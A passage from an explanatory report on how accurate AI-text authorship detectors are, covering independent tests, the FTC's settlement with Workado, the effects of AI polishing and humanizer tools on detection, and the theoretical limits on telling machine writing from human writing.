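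Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest have a separate duty to disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper that checks its AI-written articles and takes editorial responsibility for them can therefore publish them without a visible label.

California's AI Transparency Act is more specific about detection, but its requirements don't cover written text. Lawmakers passed it in 2024, and a 2025 amendment set its starting date as August 2, 2026. Providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users must offer the public a free tool for checking whether their system created or altered an image, video or audio recording. They must also embed a hidden disclosure in such content.

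## How accurate authorship detectors are in independent tests

Two studies in 2023 gave authorship detectors a bad reputation, which was deserved at the time. The leading commercial detectors have improved a lot since then. In independent tests from 2025 and 2026, the best of them rarely flagged human writing as AI and caught nearly all AI text generated from a plain prompt. They did noticeably worse when the AI imitated a particular writer. None of the tests is large enough to confirm the very low error rates some vendors advertise.

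### The verdict in 2023

Weber-Wulff and colleagues ran 14 tools on 54 documents between March and May 2023 for *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023). Nine researchers contributed six documents each: one they wrote in English, one they wrote in another language and put through a translation program, two written by ChatGPT, one ChatGPT text they edited by hand, and one ChatGPT text rewritten by a paraphrasing tool. Because the tools often gave hedged answers, the researchers scored them in four ways. No tool's average accuracy across the four reached 80%.

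That headline depends heavily on the mix of documents. A third of them were AI texts that a person or a paraphraser had altered, and the tools did badly on those. Turnitin, which came first, classified all of the other 36 documents correctly if its hedged answers count, so it lost marks only on the altered ones. (Turnitin had offered the researchers a login and knew that the documents were part of a test.)

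Eight of the 14 tools flagged none of the 18 human documents. GPTZero labeled nine of them "may include parts written by AI", and six of those nine were machine translations. GPTZero gave 42 positive results in total, so 21% of them were wrong. Weber-Wulff and colleagues wrote that half of its positive results would be false accusations, but half is the share of human documents that GPTZero flagged.

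In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors correctly identified nearly all the American essays as human-written but wrongly flagged more than half of the TOEFL essays as AI-written. Liang's later thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), gives an average false-positive rate of 61% on the 91 TOEFL essays. Of these essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

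Eighth-graders and TOEFL candidates differ in more than their first language, so Liang and colleagues also changed the wording of the essays. When ChatGPT revised the TOEFL essays to sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, so having an AI revise an essay could make it look less AI-written. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them. The essays that all seven detectors flagged also had unusually low perplexity, and writing that sticks to common words tends to have low perplexity.

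### Later tests of non-native writing

According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin responded with figures on its own detector, reporting a significant difference in false positives between native and non-native writers only for texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words.

The most reassuring independent evidence comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026), a study of 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words. Applicants in the first three of the six admissions cycles could not realistically have used ChatGPT, which was released one day before the third cycle's deadline. GPTZero flagged virtually none of their essays. The researchers found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants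 or for people who had taken the TOEFL or IELTS English tests.

These results call for some caution, partly because GPTZero gave the researchers free access to its detector. The main analysis also counted only high-confidence verdicts of "AI written", and a teacher might act on a weaker one. Applicants to a competitive American programme presumably write better English than many TOEFL candidates, too. Still, a detector that flagged 61% of essays by non-native writers could hardly have produced these results.

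Detectors that anyone can download vary much more. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 of them on documents that non-native writers had sent to Wordvice, a company that edits academic English. (One of the researchers works there.) More than 100,000 of the documents dated from 2018 to 2022, so the researchers treated any flag on them as a mistake. The false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%:

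| Detector | Flagged before editing |
|---|---|
| Log-rank (how high each word ranks among a model's predictions) | 100% |
| RoBERTa (a trained classifier) | 93.1% |
| RADAR | 88.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% |
| MAGE (a trained classifier) | 16.7% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% |

The worst of these figures probably reflect the threshold as much as the detectors. Park and colleagues converted each detector's raw score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged everything above 0.5, without adjusting the threshold for each detector. A detector that flags every document at one threshold might still score human texts lower than AI ones. The study also included no native writers, so it can't show that these detectors treat non-native writers worse.

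Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged more documents as AI-written after a native speaker edited them, while MAGE wrongly flagged fewer. Hiring an editor may therefore make a non-native writer more likely to be wrongly flagged by one detector and less likely by another.

The later results suggest that the 2023 finding no longer holds for GPTZero, at least on application essays, but that some free detectors are still unfit for judging non-native writers' work. A result for one detector may not apply to another.

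### Jabarian and Imas's test of four detectors

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran a much larger test than the 2023 ones. They collected 1,992 human texts from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. For each text, they had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write one of similar length on the same topic, for a total of 7,968 AI texts.

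They tested three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and RoBERTa, a free classifier that OpenAI trained to recognise the output of GPT-2, a much older model. The table below shows the results with every detector's threshold set at 0.5. The ranges in the third column run from the easiest to the hardest of the four AI models to detect, and those in the last column cover every combination of model and genre.

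| Detector | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.998–1 |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0.960–1 |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | 0.984–1 |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% | 0.396–0.785 |

RoBERTa missed few AI texts only because it flagged nearly every text as AI-written. Pangram had the best overall record, although GPTZero missed fewer texts from three of the four models.

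At a threshold of 0.5, Originality.ai missed 37% of the texts by Claude Opus 4. However, it nearly always scored Claude's texts above human texts of the same genre, so a user who knew this could catch most of the missed texts by lowering the threshold.

#### Results by length

All three commercial detectors made more mistakes on shorter texts, which give them less to analyze. To compare lengths, Jabarian and Imas set a separate threshold for each detector and genre to maximize the gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate. At these thresholds, Pangram flagged no human-written novels or résumés, which averaged about 970 and 790 words. It flagged 0.5% of Amazon reviews, which averaged 80 words, and 0.75% of restaurant reviews, which averaged 133. GPTZero flagged 2.4% of the Amazon reviews, and Originality.ai flagged 2.2% of the restaurant reviews.

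These figures overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same texts on which they measured the errors. The thresholds also vary widely. Pangram's was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels, and an ordinary user would not know to make that adjustment.

Jabarian and Imas also tested the detectors on passages of fewer than 50 words. Pangram flagged 2.5% of the human restaurant reviews of this length, and GPTZero flagged 3.3%. Some of the other results come from very few texts, such as Pangram's 22% miss rate on short news passages by Claude Opus 4, which was apparently two passages out of nine. Originality.ai returned no score for some passages, so the researchers left it out of this part. Pangram no longer gives verdicts on texts under 50 words, as Akinode (2025) notes in *Third-Party Pangram Evaluations*, a post on Pangram's website.

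#### Results under a policy cap

A score of 0.5 means something different on each detector's scale, so Jabarian and Imas also compared the detectors under the same policy cap on false positives. They set each detector's threshold to meet the cap as closely as possible and counted the AI texts it missed.

| Detector | AI texts missed at a 0.5% cap | AI texts missed at a 1% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1–0.35% | 0.05–0.3% |
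| Originality.ai | 0.8–23.0% | 0.4–13.7% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero detected nearly all the AI texts when false positives were capped at 1%, but none when the cap was lowered to 0.5%. It flagged about 14 of the 1,992 human texts whether the threshold was 0.1 or 0.9. A cap of 0.5% allows only nine false positives, so the threshold had to exclude some of the 14. But those texts evidently had the same top score as the AI texts, so the only way to exclude them was to flag nothing.

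#### GPTZero's objection

GPTZero replied in a post on its website that the researchers had used the wrong output from its software. Jabarian and Imas used average_generated_prob, which averages the AI probabilities of the individual sentences. The company says this number is not suitable for classifying whole documents and that the researchers should have used class_probabilities, which gives the probability of each verdict for the whole document.

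The objection seems fair, and it could well explain the strange result under the 0.5% cap. The post also reports a new run on the same texts, in which GPTZero flagged one human text and missed 52 AI texts. The company says Pangram flagged one human text and missed 85 AI texts. However, GPTZero switched both to the document-level verdict and to a version of its detector from December 2025, months after the original study. It also counted verdicts such as "Mixed" and "Lightly edited by AI" as correct flags on AI texts. The rerun therefore can't show how much of the original problem came from the researchers' choice of output, and a difference of 33 texts out of 7,968 in a vendor's own test is weak evidence that its product is better.

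(Pangram was also the strongest detector in the comparison that Anand and colleagues ran for their study of AI style.)

The choice of texts limits the original study more than the choice of output does. Half of the human texts come from novels published before 2000, and none are student essays. All of them come from public collections, which the vendors may have used to train their detectors. GPTZero says that it trains on text from the same domains but did not "explicitly" train on any of this dataset. A detector's accuracy on old novels that it may have seen in training is a weak guide to its accuracy on new essays.

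### Epoch AI's test with imitated authors

In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested newer versions of the three commercial detectors against newer AI models. It collected 495 human passages written before 2022, five from each of 99 established authors. Each passage was about 500 words long, and equal numbers came from blogs, fiction and scientific papers.

Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then each wrote two passages for every author. For the first, Epoch AI showed the model five of the author's real passages and asked for a new piece in the same style, on a subject the model chose. For the second, it gave the same model only a basic prompt on the same topic, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. This produced 297 imitations and 297 passages from basic prompts. Because the topics matched, a difference in detection between the two groups should come from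 the style.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged, out of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Plainly prompted AI passages missed, out of 297 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Imitations missed, out of 297 | 30 | 32 | 53 |
| Scientific imitations missed, out of 99 | 25 | 24 | 29 |

The detectors caught almost all of the plainly prompted text. When a model was given five sample passages to imitate, Pangram missed 10% of the imitations, GPTZero missed 11% and Originality.ai missed 18%. Epoch AI counted "Mixed" verdicts as misses because a model had written every word. A teacher would probably look into a "Mixed" verdict, and counting those as catches lowers the miss rates to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero.

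Scientific writing was the hardest genre for all three detectors. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by Gemini, and GPTZero missed 12 of them. Originality.ai did worst on scientific imitations by GPT-5.5, missing 13 of 33. In fiction, Pangram missed only one of the 99 imitations, GPTZero two and Originality.ai five. Scientific papers may be harder because they follow such strict conventions that a model given a few examples can reproduce most of what makes them look human, but Epoch AI didn't test this explanation. With 33 passages in each group, the exact percentages could easily change if the test were repeated.

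Sixteen of Originality.ai's 19 false positives were passages of human fiction, a false-positive rate of about 10% in that genre. Jabarian and Imas had found a rate of 0.1% for the same company's detector across a collection that was half novels. The two tests used different texts and possibly different versions of the detector. Epoch AI took its fiction from short-story writers with work in online archives.

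### What zero errors can prove

Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on Epoch AI's 495 human passages, but they could still wrongly flag some human writing. A detector that wrongly flags 0.5% of texts like these would have about an 8% chance (0.995⁴⁹⁵) of getting all 495 right.

Statisticians usually ask which error rates would produce a perfect record at least 5% of the time. If f is the false-positive rate and n is the number of human texts, the highest such rate solves:

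(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

For small f, the left side is close to e^(−fn). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the solution is roughly f = 3/n, which is called the rule of three. If a detector flags none of n human texts, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

A smaller test appears in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI search engines cite. Its researchers checked Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from before 2022 and also found no false positives. They reported a false-positive rate of zero, but the rule of three gives a wider range:

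| Human texts with no false flag | Highest false-positive rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 200 (*Synthetic Sources?*) | 1.5% |
| 495 (Epoch AI) | 0.6% |
| 1,992 (Jabarian and Imas, for Pangram) | 0.15% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If a university checked 10,000 human-written essays, a false-flag rate of 0.6% would mean 60 false flags and a rate of 0.01% would mean one. To confirm the lower rate, testers would need to check about 30,000 human-written texts with no false flags, or about 47,000 with one.

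The rule also assumes that the texts are independent, and Epoch AI points out that its human passages are not. A detector that flags one passage because of its author's style may flag all five of that author's passages. In the worst case, the test amounts to 99 independent samples, and the limit rises from 0.6% to 3%.

More importantly, the limit applies only to texts like those in the test. However many texts by published authors a detector correctly identifies as human, those results cannot establish how often it flags lab reports by 15-year-olds.

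### What vendors claim

In Emi and Spero's internal tests, an early Pangram model had a false-positive rate of 0.02%, or one text in 5,000. Jabarian and Imas's result for a later version is consistent with that rate, but also with one seven times as high. Outside researchers have not been able to measure the rate as precisely because they have had only a couple of thousand human documents to test on, while Pangram has millions. This uncertainty is no reason to think Pangram is wrong, but anyone who relies on a figure as low as 0.02% is relying on Pangram's own measurements, on texts it chose.

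Vendors can also make an independent test sound more precise than it was. Akinode's post quotes Jabarian and Imas's finding that Pangram still missed only around 1% of AI texts under a false-positive cap of 0.01%. On 1,992 texts, that cap equals a fifth of one false positive. The study's table shows that Pangram flagged one human text at this setting, a rate of 0.05%, or five times the cap. GPTZero uses the same collection of texts in its own post to call itself the leading choice, so a school comparing the two companies' websites would find different winners of the same test.

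#### The case against Workado

In April 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive advertising, announced a settlement with Workado, formerly called Content at Scale, over its AI Content Detector. Workado had advertised that the detector was 98.3% accurate and had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway, not Workado, built and trained the model behind the detector for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and published it under a name that included the words "academic detector". Workado sold the detector mainly for checking marketing copy and other everyday writing. It took the 98.3% figure from the students' results on academic text and ran no tests of its own.

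The students had also published results for non-academic text, where the model's best accuracy was 74.5% and, according to the complaint, it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The FTC's press release called 53% the accuracy rate, and an FTC official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". But a coin toss would also flag half of all human texts. The model got about 96% of them right, if both figures come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts. Its overall accuracy was much better than a coin toss but still far below what Workado advertised.

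Buyers had some warning about Content at Scale's detector, which flagged none of the 36 AI-written documents in Weber-Wulff and colleagues' 2023 test of 14 tools. The company may have been using a different model at the time. One of its advertisements presented false positives as a benefit, on the grounds that flagging "robotic" human writing would help the writer improve it.

The FTC finalized the settlement in August 2025. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* forbids the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. Workado must also keep its test data, along with records of how it excluded training texts from its tests and why the test texts suit the way customers use the product. The order lasts for at least 20 years.

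Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require outside testing of Workado's detector, but the agency declined, arguing that the order's evidence requirements were enough. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had described a duty to post the supporting evidence on the company's website. The final order still refers by name to a provision on public statements, but it doesn't contain one. Workado therefore has to keep its evidence and give it to the FTC on request, but the order doesn't give a school thinking of buying the detector any right to see it.

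## What editing and disguise do to detection, and whether it has a ceiling

Nearly every text in those tests was written by either a person or a model, but a lot of real writing involves both. A student may have a chatbot polish an essay she wrote, edit an essay that a chatbot wrote, or put a chatbot's essay through software that hides its origin. People disagree about what verdict a detector should give on polished human writing. Disguise can defeat the best commercial detectors, although many of the tools sold for the purpose fail. What any detector can do also has a mathematical limit, but at least some of today's failures come from weak detectors rather than that limit.

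### Human writing polished by an AI

In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had five language models polish 300 human texts to various degrees. The texts included blog posts, emails and news stories, all from before the spread of language models. In a blog entry about a new house, an "extremely minor" polish by GPT-4o mostly added commas and capital letters.

Across 12 detectors, the share of texts flagged as AI-written after minimal polishing by GPT-4o ranged from 10% to 75%. GLTR, an older detector based on word probabilities, flagged 7% of the untouched texts and 41% of the minimally polished ones. For some detectors, the rate barely changed with the amount of polishing. RoBERTa-large, for example, flagged 48% of texts after a minor polish and 52% after a major one.

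The thresholds make the commercial detectors look worse than they would in ordinary use. Saha and Feizi set each threshold where it best separated purely human texts from purely AI ones, which was 0.01 for Pangram and 0.03 for GPTZero. Few teachers would act on a score of 0.02. But Pangram flagged none of the unpolished human texts at its threshold, so polishing did raise its scores.

Two studies from 2026 used more ordinary settings and got very different results. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026; a different Saha) used conference paper reviews that scientists had written in 2017 or earlier. They told models to improve each review's grammar, flow and clarity but keep its structure and meaning, and discarded any version more than a quarter longer than the original. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic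 Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of published abstracts. The table shows how often the two leading detectors flagged polished human writing in each study.

| Study | Polishing | What counts as a flag | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and Feizi | "Extremely minor", by Llama 2 7B | A score above 0.01 or 0.03 | 43% | 65% |
| Saha and colleagues | Grammar, flow and clarity | The verdict "AI", not "Mixed" | 3.1% | 3.4% |
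| Karr and colleagues (abstracts from 2013–2015) | Better, more "human-like" prose | A score of 0.5 or more | 64% | 38% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in the researchers' prompts and in what they counted as a detection. Karr and colleagues call their edits light, but their prompt didn't limit the model to grammar and required at least some changes. They also counted any score of 0.5 or more, while Saha and Feizi counted only outright "AI" verdicts. Saha and Feizi also discarded about a third of Llama 2's "extremely minor" edits because they strayed too far from the original meaning.

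The machine-learning conference NeurIPS received more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. If people had written all of them and had a model polish them, even a 3% error rate would have produced about 2,250 false accusations. Saha and colleagues found that the model may add new content when reviewers upload the paper along with their draft or forget to tell it to preserve the content. Detectors labelled such reviews "AI" significantly more often. Grammar corrections of the kind Grammarly makes caused no comparable problem.

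#### What the right verdict would be

Whether those flags are mistakes depends on the journal's policy. If a journal bans all use of language models, a review polished with one breaks the rule, and a verdict of "human" is a miss. If another journal allows polishing, as several conferences do, a verdict of "AI" on the same review is a false accusation. In Schnell's terms for labelling rules, the two journals have chosen different functions g.

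A rule based on who supplied the ideas doesn't settle every case either. Saha and colleagues also had models expand the main points of human reviews into full reviews. On average, the points ran to 163 words and the expanded reviews to 679. The judgments came from a person, but the model wrote most of the sentences and also had the paper to draw on. They counted these reviews as violations of a polishing-only policy, while conceding that "mixed" describes them best. A reviewer who had read the paper carefully but was short of time might well object to being counted as a violator.

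Saha and Feizi recommend replacing yes-or-no verdicts with levels or probabilities. That suits the problem better, and graded detectors' scores at least change in sensible directions. *MixDetect* reports that its overall score rises after more AI editing, falls when a person edits AI text, and hardly changes when one person edits another's writing.

AI editing changes text differently from AI generation. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* compared 45,000 human and AI-generated texts with about 273,000 AI-edited ones. The generated texts had a more varied vocabulary than the human ones and a more even spread of word choices (higher entropy). AI editing raised variety only slightly and made the spread less even. It mainly changed lexical density (roughly the share of words that carry content), a measure that does little to distinguish generated text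 from human text. A detector trained only on fully generated text may therefore rely on the wrong signs when it scores an edited essay, and a higher score may not mean more editing.

A school's best option is probably to state which kinds of help it allows and treat a detector's score as evidence about wording only. Even an accurate estimate that AI changed 30% of an essay's wording would not show whether the student was allowed to make those changes or whether the argument was hers.

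### AI writing edited by a person

Human editing makes AI text harder to detect. *Beemo* (2024), which collected AI texts edited by human experts and by language models, found that detectors were more likely to mistake the experts' versions for human writing. Texts edited by GPT-4o were generally easier to recognise as machine-written than those edited by experts.

Editing has a less clear effect on style. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes an experiment by Baumler and colleagues with 81 participants. Editing moved the model's text towards each writer's own style by about half a standard deviation, but the edited text was still closer to the model's style than to what the same person wrote unaided. The participants' texts also became more alike. So whether the editing appears to have worked depends on whether a researcher measures the movement towards the writer's style or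 the distance that remains.

A person who fixes awkward phrases in a chatbot's draft can produce the same mixture of human and machine wording as a chatbot that fixes a student's draft. Anyone who wants to treat the two cases differently needs to know whether the person or the chatbot wrote the first draft. The finished text doesn't show this, but earlier drafts or a revision history may.

### AI writing altered to avoid detection

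#### Changes that affect human writing too

Researchers usually test a detector's resistance to disguise by altering AI texts and comparing them with unaltered human texts. This comparison is lopsided because human writing also goes through grammar checkers, gets reformatted and picks up stray characters.

In October 2026, Shill and Nandi published a test in which they altered both AI and human texts. They ran nine detectors that anyone can run, including Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and RADAR, on two collections of texts. They used 11 kinds of alteration in one collection and seven in the other, which gave 162 pairs of a detector and an alteration. When they compared altered AI texts with clean human ones, AUROC rose in 39 pairs, so the alteration seemed to improve detection. When they altered the human texts in the same way, no significant gain remained. In 93 of the 162 pairs, the detector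 did significantly worse than on clean text.

For example, a detector that averages word probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 on clean text. Changing characters in the AI texts in a way readers can't see raised its AUROC to 0.996, because the change pushed those texts' scores far above those of the clean human texts. But the change also raised the scores of human texts, and when both the AI and human texts were altered, the AUROC was only 0.58. At a threshold that flagged 1% of clean human texts, the detector flagged 98% of the altered human texts, and all 1,440 of them in the other collection.

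Fast-DetectGPT did better on clean text when a pair of larger models supplied the probabilities than when a smaller model did. That advantage did not protect it from the hidden change, after which it flagged 99.9% of human texts with the larger pair and 2% with the smaller model.

Cleaning the input reversed most of this damage. After a program restored the ordinary characters, the word-probability detector's false-positive rate fell from 98.5% back to 1%. But more aggressive cleaning rewrote 15% of the documents that had nothing wrong with them and raised the false-positive rate for four of the nine detectors. A teacher can't tell from a score whether the software cleaned the text first.

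When Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms, the detection rate of the Binoculars detector fell from 74% to 30% at a threshold set for 1% false positives. Detection rates fell much less for the two trained classifiers, but these had caught only about a quarter of the AI texts before the words were replaced.

A single round of paraphrasing raised Binoculars' AUROC from 0.854 to 0.935 but lowered its detection rate at the 1% threshold from 0.74 to 0.68. Judged by AUROC alone, paraphrasing would seem to have made AI-written text easier to detect.

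Shill and Nandi tested no commercial detector, so their results don't show how Pangram or GPTZero would have done, and their texts date from 2024 or earlier. For eight of the nine detectors, the choice of generator mattered more than any alteration. On unaltered text, Binoculars had a perfect AUROC for ChatGPT's writing but 0.43, worse than guessing, for one setting of MPT, an older open model. Their results are still a good reason to distrust robustness claims based on altering only the AI texts.

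#### Humanizers

Humanizers are programs that rewrite AI text so that detectors will classify it as human. Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Humanized but Still True?*, examined 11 commercial humanizers, using 33 AI-written texts and the scores of seven commercial detectors from a public leaderboard. On average, the detectors gave the least effective humanizer's output a 0.13 probability of being human and the most effective humanizer's output a 0.96 probability.

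Given that range, results for one humanizer are a poor guide to the next, and studies that use different ones can easily reach different results. Saha and colleagues paraphrased fully AI-written reviews to evade detection. Pangram still labelled 93% of them "AI" or "Mixed", and GPTZero 87%. Karr and colleagues ran AI-written and AI-polished abstracts through one commercial humanizer, and neither detector then flagged more than about 4%. The two studies also differ in text length, in whether "Mixed" counts as a detection, and possibly in the version of Pangram. In an audit by the news site Indicator, Pangram labelled 86% of 588 deliberately difficult AI samples as human, yet the auditor was fairly impressed with its overall performance.

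The results of Karr and colleagues are awkward for any school that punishes students based on a detector's score. Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts that a model had polished openly, but almost none of the AI text that someone had then disguised. A student who follows the rules on polishing could run a greater risk than one who cheats and pays to hide it. An honest student who uses a humanizer for protection may also increase that risk. Saha and colleagues found that reviews written by people and polished by a model tended to be labeled AI more often after humanizing.

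Humanizing can also damage the text. Of Wang and colleagues' 33 source texts, 20 contained at least one number, name or quoted phrase to check, and each tool changed or dropped such a detail in between 35% and 65% of those 20. Many of the quoted phrases were only sample wordings, so rewording them did little harm. Without them, the range was 11% to 58%. A program did the checking, and Wang and colleagues validated it with AI systems, not people. The tools that evaded detectors best were not clearly the ones that changed the most facts, so a buyer can't assume that a tool that is worse at evading detectors will keep the figures intact.

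Rewriting mostly changes a text's wording and leaves its content alone, so detectors can still use the content. *Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) has a language model make two new versions of the text being checked. One keeps the main points in plain wording, for example as a summary, and the other keeps the style but replaces the subject matter. An existing detector such as Fast-DetectGPT scores the original and both versions, and a small classifier combines the three scores. On texts that people or programs had humanized, this raised AUROC by 22% and the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate by 13%, compared with a strong existing detector. Apparently, detectors can recognise a model's choice of content as well as its wording. If that holds up, they might one day distinguish a student's polished argument from a chatbot's disguised one, though Bao, Rong and colleagues designed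 their method only to catch disguise.

Paraphrasing can also make watermarks harder to detect. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) found that repeated paraphrasing cut the detection rate for a green-list watermark from 99.3% to 9.7% at a 1% false-positive rate, usually with only a slight loss of quality.

### Whether detection has a ceiling

Sadasivan and colleagues also argued that detection would get harder as models improved, however good the detectors became. Their argument uses the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine writing. For any set of texts, there is a gap between the chance that a human text falls in the set and the chance that a machine text does. TV is the largest such gap. It is 0 if people and the model write each text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

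At a given threshold, a detector flags a particular set of texts, so the gap between its detection rate and its false-positive rate can't exceed TV. Applying this at every false-positive rate from 0 to 100% and adding up the area gives a bound on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. At a false-positive rate of 1%, no detector could catch more than 21% of the machine texts.

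A simple case shows where 0.68 comes from. Suppose 20% of the model's texts are ones that no person would write, 20% of people's texts are ones that the model would never write, and the other 80% on each side are the same texts in the same proportions. If one text is drawn from each side, both come from the shared part with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The detector can then only guess, so it ranks them correctly half the time. In the remaining 36% of draws, at least one text could have come from only one side, so the detector ranks the pair correctly. Its overall chance of being right is 0.64 / 2 + 0.36 = 0.68.

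The inequality is an undisputed theorem, but the prediction also assumes that more advanced models have a smaller TV from human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues call this assumption intuitive but hard to test, because there are far too many possible texts to estimate their probabilities directly. They checked it on artificial three-token sequences and on four sizes of GPT-2, with its vocabulary merged into five groups of tokens. In both cases, larger models came closer to the original distribution.

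Those models had only learned to imitate their training text. The chatbots students use have also been through post-training, which Anand and colleagues found makes their writing much easier for Pangram to recognise, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily write more like a person.

#### The reply: collect more text

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but point out that TV depends on how much text the detector gets. Their example is a Twitter account that may be a bot, which can be judged on many posts instead of one.

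In the simple case above, each machine text has an 80% chance of being one that a person might also have written. The chance that ten independent texts are all like that is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. The distance between batches of ten is therefore 0.893, and the bound on AUROC rises from 0.68 to 0.994.

Extra texts improve detection more slowly if the model and people differ only in how often they do things. Suppose 60% of the model's texts are formal and 40% of people's are, with no other difference. TV is again 0.2, but no single text is conclusive, and even 25 texts raise TV only to about 0.69. In general, Chakraborty and colleagues find that the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples that number. As long as TV isn't exactly zero, enough text can in theory bring AUROC as close to 1 as desired. In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two independent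 texts instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

The two papers are consistent because they apply the same formula to different amounts of text. Sadasivan and colleagues' bound applies to whatever the detector judges, whether one essay or a hundred posts. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the distance can be large for a hundred posts even when it is small for one.

The result assumes independent samples, but the sentences of an essay share a topic and an author, so the twentieth adds less evidence than the first. When Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to samples that depend on one another, detection requires more text. A platform investigating an account with thousands of posts is in a better position than a teacher with one 500-word essay, who can hardly ask for nine more written under the same conditions.

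#### What current accuracy implies

The same inequality also gives a minimum for TV. Since a detector's detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV, TV must be at least the difference between the two rates. Pangram caught 98.3% of the fully AI-written reviews in Saha and colleagues' study and flagged no human ones, so the TV between those two kinds of review was at least about 0.98. The human reviews had been public for years and may have been in Pangram's training data, which would make this estimate somewhat optimistic. For ordinary chatbot prose of a few hundred words, the ceiling on detection is currently so high that it hardly matters.

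That minimum is lower when models imitate a particular author. The same subtraction gives about 0.90 for the passages in which Epoch AI had models do this, and about 0.75 for the scientific ones.

But a detector's failure can't show that the distance is small. Wang and colleagues ran several detectors on the same US government texts, comparing human originals with versions that one AI had rewritten and another had humanized. At a 5% false-positive rate, Binoculars caught 8% of the humanized versions, which by itself would establish a distance of only 0.03. Jev, a general-purpose model that chooses between stated options, caught 57%, so the distance was really at least 0.52. Binoculars had missed differences that were there to find. (Jev was no finished product either. At the more obvious threshold of 0.5, it called 24% of the human originals AI.)

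Detection does have a ceiling when AI only lightly polishes a text. If one student corrects her own commas and another has a chatbot correct them, they may hand in the same sentences. The distance between the human-edited and AI-edited texts is then zero, and Chakraborty and colleagues' result implies that collecting more of them doesn't help.

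## What a flag can show about one writer and about a whole body of text

A detector can estimate the share of a newspaper's text that AI wrote more reliably than it can show that AI wrote one particular column. Anyone who knows how often the detector wrongly flags human writing can subtract the expected number of false flags from the total number of flags. But this doesn't show which flags were false, so it can't settle whether a columnist accused of using AI did so.

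### Estimating how much text is AI-written

The denominator of the precision formula, with d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate, is the share of texts that the detector flags:

flagged share = true share × d + (1 − true share) × f

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

Suppose a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 90% flags 12% of 10,000 articles. The true share of AI-written articles is (0.12 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 12.4%. The detector wrongly flags about 88 human articles and misses about 124 AI-written ones, so the mistakes nearly cancel out. If it flags only 1.5% of the articles, the true share is (0.015 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 0.6%, and about 99 of the 150 flags are wrong.

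When the flagged share is this low, the estimate depends heavily on f. If the false-positive rate were really 1.3%, the estimate would fall from 0.6% to 0.2%. The same change would only lower the 12.4% estimate to 12.1%. Checking more articles reduces chance variation but doesn't correct a mistake about f.

#### AI use in American newspapers

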